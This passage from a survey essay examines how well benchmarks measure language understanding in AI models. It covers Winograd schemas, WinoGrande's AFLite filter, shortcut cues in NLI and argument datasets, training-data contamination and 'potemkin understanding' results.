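Porada also compared LingMess with a much larger system, Link-Append, with both trained on OntoNotes. Link-Append did better on four of five other datasets, but LingMess did better on LitBank, a collection of English literature, by 65.5 to 64.3. LitBank labels only pronouns and a few categories, such as people, places and vehicles. Porada suggests that this narrower labelling favoured LingMess because LingMess tends to link fewer expressions. The explanation is plausible, but LitBank's test set has only ten documents, and a gap of 1.2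 points could easily disappear with ten different ones.

The evidence of a problem with discriminant validity is stronger. Researchers publish coreference scores partly to show that a new design improves on older ones. Published scores on OntoNotes rose from 76.9 for a 2018 design to 81.4 for LingMess, but the newer systems also used stronger language models. When Porada and Xiyuan Zou gave both designs the same language model and tuned them in the same way, the 2018 design scored 81.2 and LingMess scored 81.7 on another portion of OntoNotes. This suggests that the published improvement came mostly from the stronger language models rather than the new designs.

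Convergent validity can fail too. In Porada's experiments, language models did better than specialised systems on Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun puzzles designed to be hard, but worse on some of the pronouns in ordinary text.

### Measuring validity with statistics

Psychologists often check convergent and discriminant validity with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden abilities that could account for scores on many tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies it to language models. The basic equation is

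x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is the list of its hidden abilities, L records how much each test depends on each ability, and e covers anything peculiar to a test, such as confusing wording. Researchers observe only x, so they use a program to find the L and f that best reproduce how scores on different tests rise and fall together. Two reading tests should depend heavily on the same ability, and a geography quiz should depend on it less.

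Kearns used the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. Using the standard method, Kearns found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac, who had studied the same public leaderboard, found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability".

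Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. His own method accounts for size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, because no score can exceed 100%. With it, he found three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He associates the first with simple counting and parsing, the second with reasoning and a feel for things like sarcasm, and the third with keeping track of a situation over many steps.

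The results don't fully support his explanation. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left out size, he got nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The single large factor therefore seems to have split because of the curve, not because he allowed for size. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the large factor. And a link with size wouldn't show that the factor isn't an ability. Older children read better than younger ones, and a researcher comparing children of different ages would want to allow for that, but it doesn't mean that reading tests only measure age.

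Kearns also tested predictive validity by hiding one task at a time and using the other 18 to help predict the best models' scores on it. His method had a lower average error than the closest competing method, 1.16 against 1.47, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. However, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 64% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate. The sample also contains less information than its 4,395 models would suggest. Ilić and Gignac had cut their list from 3,862 models to 591, mainly to remove redundant ones.

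Kearns's method is still useful for finding out whether a benchmark measures something distinct. But the number of abilities it finds depends on assumptions about the shape of the scores, so a researcher can't conclude from the results alone that "understanding" is one of those abilities. The 19 tasks are all multiple-choice, and Kearns acknowledges that they bear little resemblance to real situations.

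### Giving human tests to models

Researchers often give models tests that linguists and psychologists designed for people. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. For example, a tired person who loses track of a long sentence hasn't forgotten any grammar. Linguists test performance to learn about competence.

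Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that a test that reveals competence in humans can't reveal it in language models, because models learn language by different mechanisms and, in their view, don't have competence in the human sense. They compare birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but by very different means. They don't object to testing what models do, as long as nobody draws the same conclusions about competence as they would for a person.

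Their caution fits Block's point that two systems can behave alike but work differently. For the same reason, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes treating good output as only one part of the evidence for an ability. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) warn of "unlicensed generalizations", in which researchers assume that success on a task indicates a broader ability in models because it does in people.

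An optician's chart is a valid test of eyesight for people but not for a phone app that recognises printed letters, even if both get the same score. A person who can read the bottom line can almost certainly also see a pedestrian across the road, because people use the same eyes for both. The app might read the chart perfectly, but that would be little evidence that it can recognise pedestrians.

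But nobody observes competence directly in people either. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) argues against Chomsky that every sign of a language faculty comes from performance. Linguists infer from what a child says that the child knows how to form plurals. If performance can justify that inference for a child, it is hard to see why no amount of performance could justify a similar one for a machine.

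Callegari and Simonsen could reply that the judgment about children also rests on likeness, as Searle said of animals, since children have brains like ours and learn in similar ways. That is a good reason to demand more evidence for a model, but not to think that such evidence can't exist. Researchers can give models a wider range of tasks, and they can also look inside them. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, by He, Nie and colleagues, looks inside models to separate their competence from their performance. If "competence in the human sense" means competence acquired the way humans acquire it, then models lack it by definition and no test is necessary, though they may still have another kind of competence that deserves the name.

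Failures are just as hard to interpret. Leivada and her co-authors asked language models whether sentences were grammatically correct, and found that the models tended to answer yes. People in that study had to press one of two keys, while the models could reply in any form. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) re-examined the same material, giving the models the question that people had seen and also comparing the probabilities the models assigned to matched pairs of sentences. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but one model.

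Young children would also do badly if they had to judge grammar explicitly, although Lupyan notes that they use language in sophisticated ways before they can make such judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that comparisons can be unfair when people get instructions and practice and models get neither. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if no other explanation is equally good. This rule is sensible, but a determined defender could always find another explanation for a model's failure, so that explanation needs to be tested too, as the bias towards "yes" was.

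The differences between models and people matter most when they lead to different mistakes. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that models often match or beat people on language tasks, but that their performance can fall quickly when test material differs from their training data. Some models can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it, which some researchers call Potemkin understanding. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who explains metaphor well will recognise one in a poem, but a model has to be tested on both.

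## How systems passed tests by shortcuts

A shortcut is a regularity in a test that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested. For example, a model that correctly answers 70 of 100 reading questions after the testers have deleted the passages is using a shortcut. In 2010 Levesque proposed a test that he hoped would rule out shortcuts. Within ten years a language model scored 90% on it, and two of the test's designers later concluded that it had not measured what they wanted.

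### One changed word

Levesque named his test the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, the creator of SHRDLU. Winograd's 1972 thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", most readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about councils and demonstrations.

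A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example appears in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase.

Testers choose one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will pick the suitcase in both versions, so it will be right about "small" and wrong about "big". Over many schemas it will score about 50%, the same as guessing. A program that relies on any other clue the two sentences share, such as word order or sentence length, will do no better. Only the changed word can help, and Levesque and colleagues thought a program could use it only by understanding the situation described, such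 as why one object might not fit inside another.

They also set three conditions for a good schema:

- People should find it so easy that they don't notice the ambiguity.
- The kinds of thing involved must not give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, because pills can't be pregnant.
- It should be "Google-proof", meaning that nobody could find the answer by counting which words occur together in a large collection of text. An early draft had a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast. Since "fast" often occurs near "racecar", they changed the racecar to a delivery truck.

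To pass, a program would have to come close to human accuracy, presumably near 100%, on schemas it had never seen. Levesque and colleagues called it "wildly implausible" that word statistics could reveal the answer to Winograd's example. They claimed only that a program that passed would be doing something that shows thinking in people, not that it would really be thinking.

Some researchers doubted the Winograd Schema Challenge from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter predicted that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow kind of problem and make no progress on understanding. Others suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers, but the designers decided against this because they saw no clear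 way to grade the explanations.

### From guessing to 90%

The designers ran the Winograd Schema Challenge as a competition only once, in 2016. Good schemas were hard to write, and Davis managed about three an hour. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz therefore planned a first round that used pronouns from books and articles, and kept the schemas for a second round (*Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*). In one first-round example, adapted from *Little Women*, Mrs. March feeds a mother, while "she" dresses the baby "as tenderly as if it had been her own". To work out that "she" is Mrs. March, the reader has to see that a woman who treats a baby as if it were hers is not its mother.

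A program needed at least 90% to reach the second round, or a score within three points of human agreement if that was higher. Six programs entered, and the best scored 58%.

The table shows scores on the standard collection of 273 sentences, as Kocijan and colleagues report them. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Neural network trained on pairs of causes and effects | 52.8% |
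| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Early language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, an improved BERT, with further training on similar schemas | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without further training | 88.3% |

People scored 92% in one study of these schemas and 96.5% in another.

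To test early language models, researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate, which gave "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big". The model assigned each version a probability, and the more probable one counted as its answer. Nobody had to tell the model about containers, and whatever it had picked up about trophies, suitcases and fitting came from predicting text.

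### What the designers concluded

Some of the schemas broke the designers' own rules because simple word associations were enough to answer them. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 of these among the 273. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the program must say which of the two has to be repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score only 57%. Such associations could explain the 57.1% that hand-written rules scored in 2018, but not the language models' scores, which were all higher.

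Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed high scores more broadly to lenient scoring, flaws that remained in the data, and knowledge that had leaked in from large training sets. Scores fell sharply when they corrected for these. They studied systems with further training on pronoun problems, so their results don't explain how GPT-3 got 88% without such training.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the original designers, concluded that the challenge had met two of its three goals. It was easy for people and easy to score, but it did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. Its coverage was narrow, and only one schema, for instance, involved reasoning about what somebody else believes. They also thought they had been wrong to assume that a program would need common sense to work out pronouns just because people use it to do so. This seems their most important conclusion, since the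 changed word protects the test only if that assumption is true. Changing the word rules out clues that both sentences share, but not subtle statistical patterns involving the word itself.

Their evidence that the models lacked common sense has held up less well. Part of it was that the models gave nonsensical answers to other questions, which current models do much less often, and that some chose the right noun but could not pick out the right explanation for it. For future tests, they suggested asking systems to answer open questions about a long document or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Many current tests of AI agents take the second approach.

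### A larger set and a filter

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that the high scores came partly from patterns that the schema writers had introduced without noticing. They paid crowd workers 40 cents a pair to write new schemas. Each worker had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which made the topics more varied. The workers wrote 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 passed.

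The researchers then removed questions that a computer could answer from superficial patterns, using a procedure called AFLite:

1. Give RoBERTa some further training on 6,000 of the questions, then throw those questions away.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
3. Train 64 very simple classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, to predict the answers from the numbers. Test each classifier on the questions that it did not train on.
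4. Give each question a score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove up to 500 of the questions with the highest scores, as long as their scores are at least 75%.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until a round removes fewer than 500.

The procedure left 12,282 questions. One pair it removed was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. A program can match the good word with the thing the monkey loved without understanding the sentence. People can miss a pattern like this because each question looks reasonable by itself.

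RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94.0% for people. It scored 50% when it saw only the words around the blank, so it wasn't just matching nearby words. But it reached 79.1% only after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had rejected. When trained on just the 9,248 filtered questions, it did no better than guessing. It may have learned something useful from the rejected questions about the things they describe, or the filtered test may still have contained patterns that the simple classifiers had missed.

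Systems soon scored well on WinoGrande. UNICORN reached 91.3% in 2021. Among general-purpose models, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4. Some of the remaining errors must be due to flawed questions. One question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, in a sentence that has already mentioned round tables and square tablecloths.

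### Harder puzzles and ordinary pronouns

Researchers who use especially difficult examples often assume that a system that does well on them will also do well on ordinary ones. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, stated a precise version of this assumption. Let U(A, C) be the accuracy of system A on the difficult set C, and let D be a set of ordinary examples. Then for any two systems A and B,

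U(A, C) > U(B, C) ⟹ U(A, D) > U(B, D)

In words, whichever system is better on the hard examples should also be better on the ordinary ones.

They tested this on 11 datasets. Six used pronouns from existing text, such as news, exam passages and Wikipedia, and five used puzzles like Winograd's. Every question offered two candidates, one of them correct. The main comparison was between Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model given 32 worked examples first, and Maverick, a smaller system trained specifically on the coreference labels in OntoNotes.

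| Dataset | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles** | | |
| Original Winograd schemas | 82% | 71% |
| WinoGrande questions about people | 80% | 60% |
| Puzzles written by students | 82% | 78% |
| KnowRef, altered sentences from the web | 73% | 87% |
| **Ordinary text** | | |
| OntoNotes | 87% | 96% |
| OntoGUM | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo | 88% | 94% |
| GAP, from Wikipedia | 77% | 88% |
| ARRAU, news and conversations | 87% | 90% |

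Llama scored higher than Maverick on every puzzle set except KnowRef, whose sentences come from web forums and so may be more like ordinary text. Maverick scored higher on every set of ordinary pronouns in the table. Its lead on OntoNotes is largely due to training on that dataset, since a version trained on PreCo scored only 71% there, well below Llama. But the OntoNotes version also beat Llama on four sets of ordinary text that were not in its training data, so the assumption seems to be false for these two systems.

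Porada and Cheung tested whether Llama was overlooking clues such as gender and number by stating them in the question, but its accuracy on ARRAU hardly changed. They suggest instead that Winograd schemas happen to suit language models. The right answer to a schema is the noun that most plausibly replaces the pronoun, and choosing a plausible word is close to what the model does in training. They did not test this explanation, and they expected larger models to do better on ordinary pronouns. The result is a reason not to rank systems by Winograd schemas alone, but it isn't evidence that language models can't follow pronouns, since Llama got more than three-quarters of the ordinary ones right.

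### Guessing from half of the question

Textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, has had worse problems. To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence about it that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A second dataset, MultiNLI, used the same method with more varied texts.

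Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the worker's sentence without the caption. It should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which would be right about a third of the time.

| Test set | Most common label | Second sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
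| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, unfamiliar kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier worked because the workers wrote each type of sentence in predictable ways. To write a false sentence quickly, they often used "nobody" or "no", or said that somebody was sleeping. To write one that might be true, they added a detail, such as a reason. To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors." The problem extended beyond those two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Adam Poliak and colleagues found that predicting the label from the second sentence alone was more accurate than always choosing the most common label on six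 of ten entailment datasets.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar texts, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. The overall scores therefore exaggerated what these systems could do. Still, a system that relied only on the classifier's cues would have got nearly all the hard questions wrong, so the systems must also have used the captions.

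Later models did better, and by 2021 the best scored about 93% on SNLI. Even if all of their mistakes were on the hard third of the questions, they would have got about 79% of those right, more than any of the 2018 systems. Researchers have tried having language models write the sentences, but this doesn't remove the shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on only the second sentences of such data and found them highly accurate. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did better on other models' sentences than on people's, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns.

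### Matching words

A system that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut. In entailment data, when all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the second usually follows. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems had learned three rules of this kind. Each rule says that the first sentence entails the second if

- the second uses only words from the first, which wrongly implies that "The lawyer thanked the judge" entails "The judge thanked the lawyer"
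- the second is an unbroken string of words from the first, which wrongly implies that "The singer near the judge smiled" entails "The judge smiled"
- the second is a complete grammatical unit within the first, which wrongly implies that "If the judge smiled, the lawyer left" entails "The judge smiled".

The HANS test contained many examples where the shortcut rules fail. BERT, then one of the strongest models, had learned entailment from MultiNLI and scored well there, but it did very poorly on HANS. It usually predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. When the second sentence didn't follow, BERT scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, which is stronger evidence that it relied on the rules than a low score alone would be.

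In 2022 Chenglei Si and colleagues reported that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, was nearly as accurate on HANS as on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa's accuracy dropped considerably more between MultiNLI and HANS.

### The word "not"

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test that seemed much harder to pass by shortcuts. It has about 2,000 arguments from comments on news articles. Each consists of a claim and a reason, and the system has to choose which of two unstated assumptions connects them. For example, one argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. It works if other search engines don't redirect to Google, and fails if they all do.

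BERT scored as high as 77% on a test of choosing which of two assumptions completes an argument, only three points below people without training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao because BERT had no obvious source for the knowledge of the world that these arguments require. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), they found that the right assumption contained certain words more often than the wrong one. The most useful of these words was "not". When only one of the two assumptions contained it, choosing that one was right 61% of the time.

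To remove these cues, they added a copy of every argument with the claim reversed. The claim became that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the reason and the two assumptions stayed the same, and the right answer switched. "Not" now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, so the cues could account for all of its earlier success. Researchers have published little about how newer models do on this dataset. Current models can usually explain why the answer switches when the claim does, but explaining single examples doesn't show how accurate they are on the whole dataset.

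### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018 researchers combined nine existing tasks into a benchmark called GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and averaged the results into one score. Four of the nine tested forms of entailment, including MultiNLI, so systems could raise their score for "understanding" by using the shortcuts in that dataset. BERT scored about 80 in October 2018, and people scored 87. Several systems exceeded the human score in mid-2019. The benchmark was then saturated, meaning scores were too near the top to show which systems were better.

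One GLUE task consisted of Winograd schemas rewritten as entailment questions, such as whether the councilmen sentence implies that the demonstrators feared violence. In 2018 BERT did no better on it than a program that always gave the more common answer, which is right about 65% of the time. In May 2019 Kocijan and colleagues changed the questions back into pronoun problems, gave BERT further training on similar problems, and got 74.7%. A month later another team reached 89.0%. The task was one of nine, so going from 65% to 89% added almost three points to a system's overall score. Some of that gain came from changing the format, so the earlier low scores had understated what such models could do, whereas scores earned through shortcuts overstate it.

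SuperGLUE replaced GLUE in May 2019 with eight tasks on which people still had a clear lead. The human score was 89.8, and two systems passed it in January 2021. In 2026, GLUE, SuperGLUE and the original Winograd schemas cannot separate the leading models, whose developers now mostly report results on longer and harder tasks. WinoGrande has stayed in use longest, mainly as a quick check on smaller models.

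### Answers in the training data

The web text that developers use to train language models may include the test questions, which would let a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Levesque and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2012, noting that their schemas were Google-proof only as long as nobody had posted the answers on the web. But they had published more than 100 schemas online with the answers.

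Porada and Cheung cite an estimate that up to 30% of the schemas in the Winograd test may be in the text used to train Llama and other models. OpenAI found 132 schemas in GPT-3's training data, although in a different format from the test. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the schemas that an automatic check classed as clean, so leaked questions seem to have had a small effect in this case. Porada and Cheung also found the same pattern of results on datasets that had probably not leaked, including OntoNotes and WinoGrande.

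Researchers can also leak test questions through the examples they choose for further training. Many training examples in GLUE's Winograd task also appear in the standard collection of 273 Winograd sentences, so a researcher who trains a system on the GLUE examples and tests it on that collection is partly testing its memory.

### How well the remedies work

Paired questions are the best protection against clues that researchers haven't thought of, since any clue that both questions share cancels out. To get the full benefit, the scorer should give credit only when a system gets both right. Guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%. A system that gets 90% of single questions right could get anywhere from 80% to 90% of the pairs right, depending on how its mistakes are distributed. But good pairs are hard to write, as Davis discovered, and a system can still use patterns that involve the changed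 word.

Filtering takes less work, but it removes only the shortcuts that the filter can detect, and it can create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers delete every false sentence containing "no", the word will appear mostly in sentences with the other labels, and a system can learn that pattern instead. They suggest balancing such words across the labels, as Niven and Kao did with their mirror images. Filtering also damaged the pairs in WinoGrande, because AFLite often removed one question and kept its partner. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their partner, so the test lost much of the protection against shortcuts that made Winograd schemas attractive.

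Private test sets prevent leaks if people use them. WinoGrande's creators never published the answers to its test questions, but according to *WinoWhat*, researchers have responded by reporting results on the validation set, whose answers are public. Test questions are also hard to keep private when a company runs the model on its own computers, because testers have to send the company the questions. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and has kept them in reserve, but a set like that stops being useful once somebody uses it.

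### People use shortcuts too

One objection is that people don't read as carefully as these tests assume. The linguist Andrew Kehler rewrote Winograd's example so that the demonstrators "were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". The facts are the same, but readers now generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators. They are apparently relying on sentence structure, the kind of clue that the changed word was supposed to make useless. The crowd workers who wrote "nobody" whenever they needed a false sentence were also taking a shortcut. If people understand language despite taking shortcuts, it seems unfair to deny that a model does because it takes them too.

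The objection is right that using a shortcut doesn't prove a lack of understanding, and some shortcuts are hard to distinguish from knowledge. For example, a person who assumes that the roof is what needs repairing knows something true about roofs. But people learn their shortcuts from ordinary language, so the shortcuts mostly work there. BERT learned to prefer assumptions containing "not" from one dataset, and this preference stopped helping once Niven and Kao balanced the answers.

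People can also notice when a shortcut has failed. Davis once read in an article that the novelist Jim Powell had found letters from the Victorian writer George Meredith to "his great-great-grandmother". Davis took "his" to mean Meredith's, though hardly anyone can write to their own great-great-grandmother. He realised his mistake when he read further.

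## Tests that change the question or the language

A Winograd schema changes only one word in a sentence, and by 2020 language models could handle that. Researchers have since tried larger changes. Some tests ask a model to use a concept that it has just defined. Others ask plain questions about small scenes that the model is unlikely to have read about, or invent a language and give the model only a description of its rules. Familiar wording should help much less on these tests. Most of the models tested succeeded on some parts and failed on others, and such mixed results are harder to interpret than a score near 100% or near chance.

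### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o once clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote words for an ABAB poem, but the words didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when asked. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

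Their argument starts with why exams work on people. A teacher can't ask a student about every possible poem, but people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

To make this precise, let X be all the texts that bear on a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation is a function

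f : X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to the texts that count as haikus on that interpretation and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone S is a smallest set of texts for which

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three short lines. A single 5-8-5 poem about a motorway is then a keystone, because only people with the first, correct view will say that it isn't a haiku. But a model might give the same answer by applying a rule that all haikus are about nature. It would pass the test and still misclassify other poems.

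A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct one, f*. Human exams are therefore valid for models if models can misunderstand only in the ways that people do. This argument is a more exact form of Callegari and Simonsen's objection to using human tests on models, and unlike theirs, it leads to an experiment.

Mancoridis and colleagues started with definitions, since most people would assume that someone who can define a haiku knows what one is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, nine ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then judged whether examples fitted each concept, wrote examples that had to meet given requirements,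 and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit. In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a non-example and then, in a new conversation, had to say which it was.

The first three columns of figures show how often each model went wrong on concepts that it had defined correctly.

| Model | Misjudged an example | Wrote a wrong example | Made a wrong edit | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
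| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first and last columns, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the figures in those two to make guessing score 1. The average for misjudged examples therefore appears as 0.55, although the models got only about 28% of them wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. But the post mistakenly halves every column, including the two for writing and editing, which were never doubled. The correct average for writing and editing is 40%, not 20%.

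The post's more serious objection is that nobody tested people on the items. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, and plenty of people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write a line of iambic pentameter. If so, the definition is not a keystone for sonnets, and a model that fails on them may be making a mistake that people also make. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need several questions. When they also required a model to judge some examples correctly before testing it on ten more, its results improved only modestly.

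Some items also test more than understanding of the concept. One prompt might ask for a paradox that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". A game theory prompt could ask for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, which someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get wrong. For the biases, models had to judge submissions to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists labelled each submission, and the majority label counted as correct. Even so, the post's author doubts that people would go wrong 20–30% of the time, which seems right for simple items like the rhymes.

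Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test without human labels. After correctly answering a question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and later graded the answers. The test counted about 31% of the grades as wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, the model worked out correctly that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The researchers call the rate a lower bound because a wrong answer that the model marks as correct doesn't count against it. But the method treats every slip as a misunderstanding, even though a person who knows what third cousins are can still miscount generations.

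Models that reason at length before answering contradicted themselves less but were not clearly better at using concepts. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, contradicted itself far less than V3 but made more wrong edits. A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency alone is a poor sign of understanding.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later evidence comes from different tasks. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) is about markets in which rival sellers choose where to locate. In one set of 135 judgments, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle 37 times and acted correctly once. The newer GPT-5-mini stated it 36 times and acted correctly 20 times. Both are small models, well behind the best of 2026. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models can tell when a programming term appears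 in the wrong context, but they reject some correct definitions and fail to notice when others are incomplete. The gap had not disappeared by mid-2026, at least in the models these researchers tested.

The failures count most directly against understanding as Ho and Wang define it, which is recognising and producing instances of a concept. They are weaker evidence about whether a model recovers a speaker's intent, because a model that writes a bad slant rhyme has usually understood that the user wanted a slant rhyme.

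### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Grammar produces the opposite gap. Most English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are here" without being able to state the rule, and a language model can likewise prefer the right verb but answer badly when asked about it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' preferences with their answers. For example, they could give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are", or they could quote the same words and ask which word was most likely to come next. If the model could report its own probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

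Hu and Levy tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks included choosing between "arrow" and "interview" to finish "The archer released the", and between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Comparing the probabilities a model gave to each option generally produced results as good as or better than asking it a question. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the models' answers matched the probabilities. They concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested.

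In one disputed negative result, from Leivada, Dentella and Günther, models tended to answer "yes" to grammar questions. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* reports that the models did almost perfectly on the same material when researchers compared the probabilities of matched pairs, except on nested sentences like "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", on which people scored only 47%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also beat people when given the question in the form that people had seen. The answer key was doubtful in places. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human participants accepted sentences of that type. According to the 2024 review *Language Models as Models of Language*, the original negative results need strong qualification.

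The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on the sentence's meaning as well as its grammar, so "Me want coffee" may well be more probable than a grammatical sentence about an accordion the size of an aphid. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, confirmed this with 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. Probabilities were informative when the two sentences in a pair differed little in meaning, but they separated unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly. Researchers can therefore use them to compare versions of a sentence, but not to judge whether a single sentence is grammatical.

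The choice of method matters less for larger models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports results for Google's Gemma 3 models before they were trained to follow instructions. In the languages with the most resources, accuracy from probabilities was 47 points higher than accuracy from questions for the model with one billion parameters, and seven points higher for the model with 27 billion.

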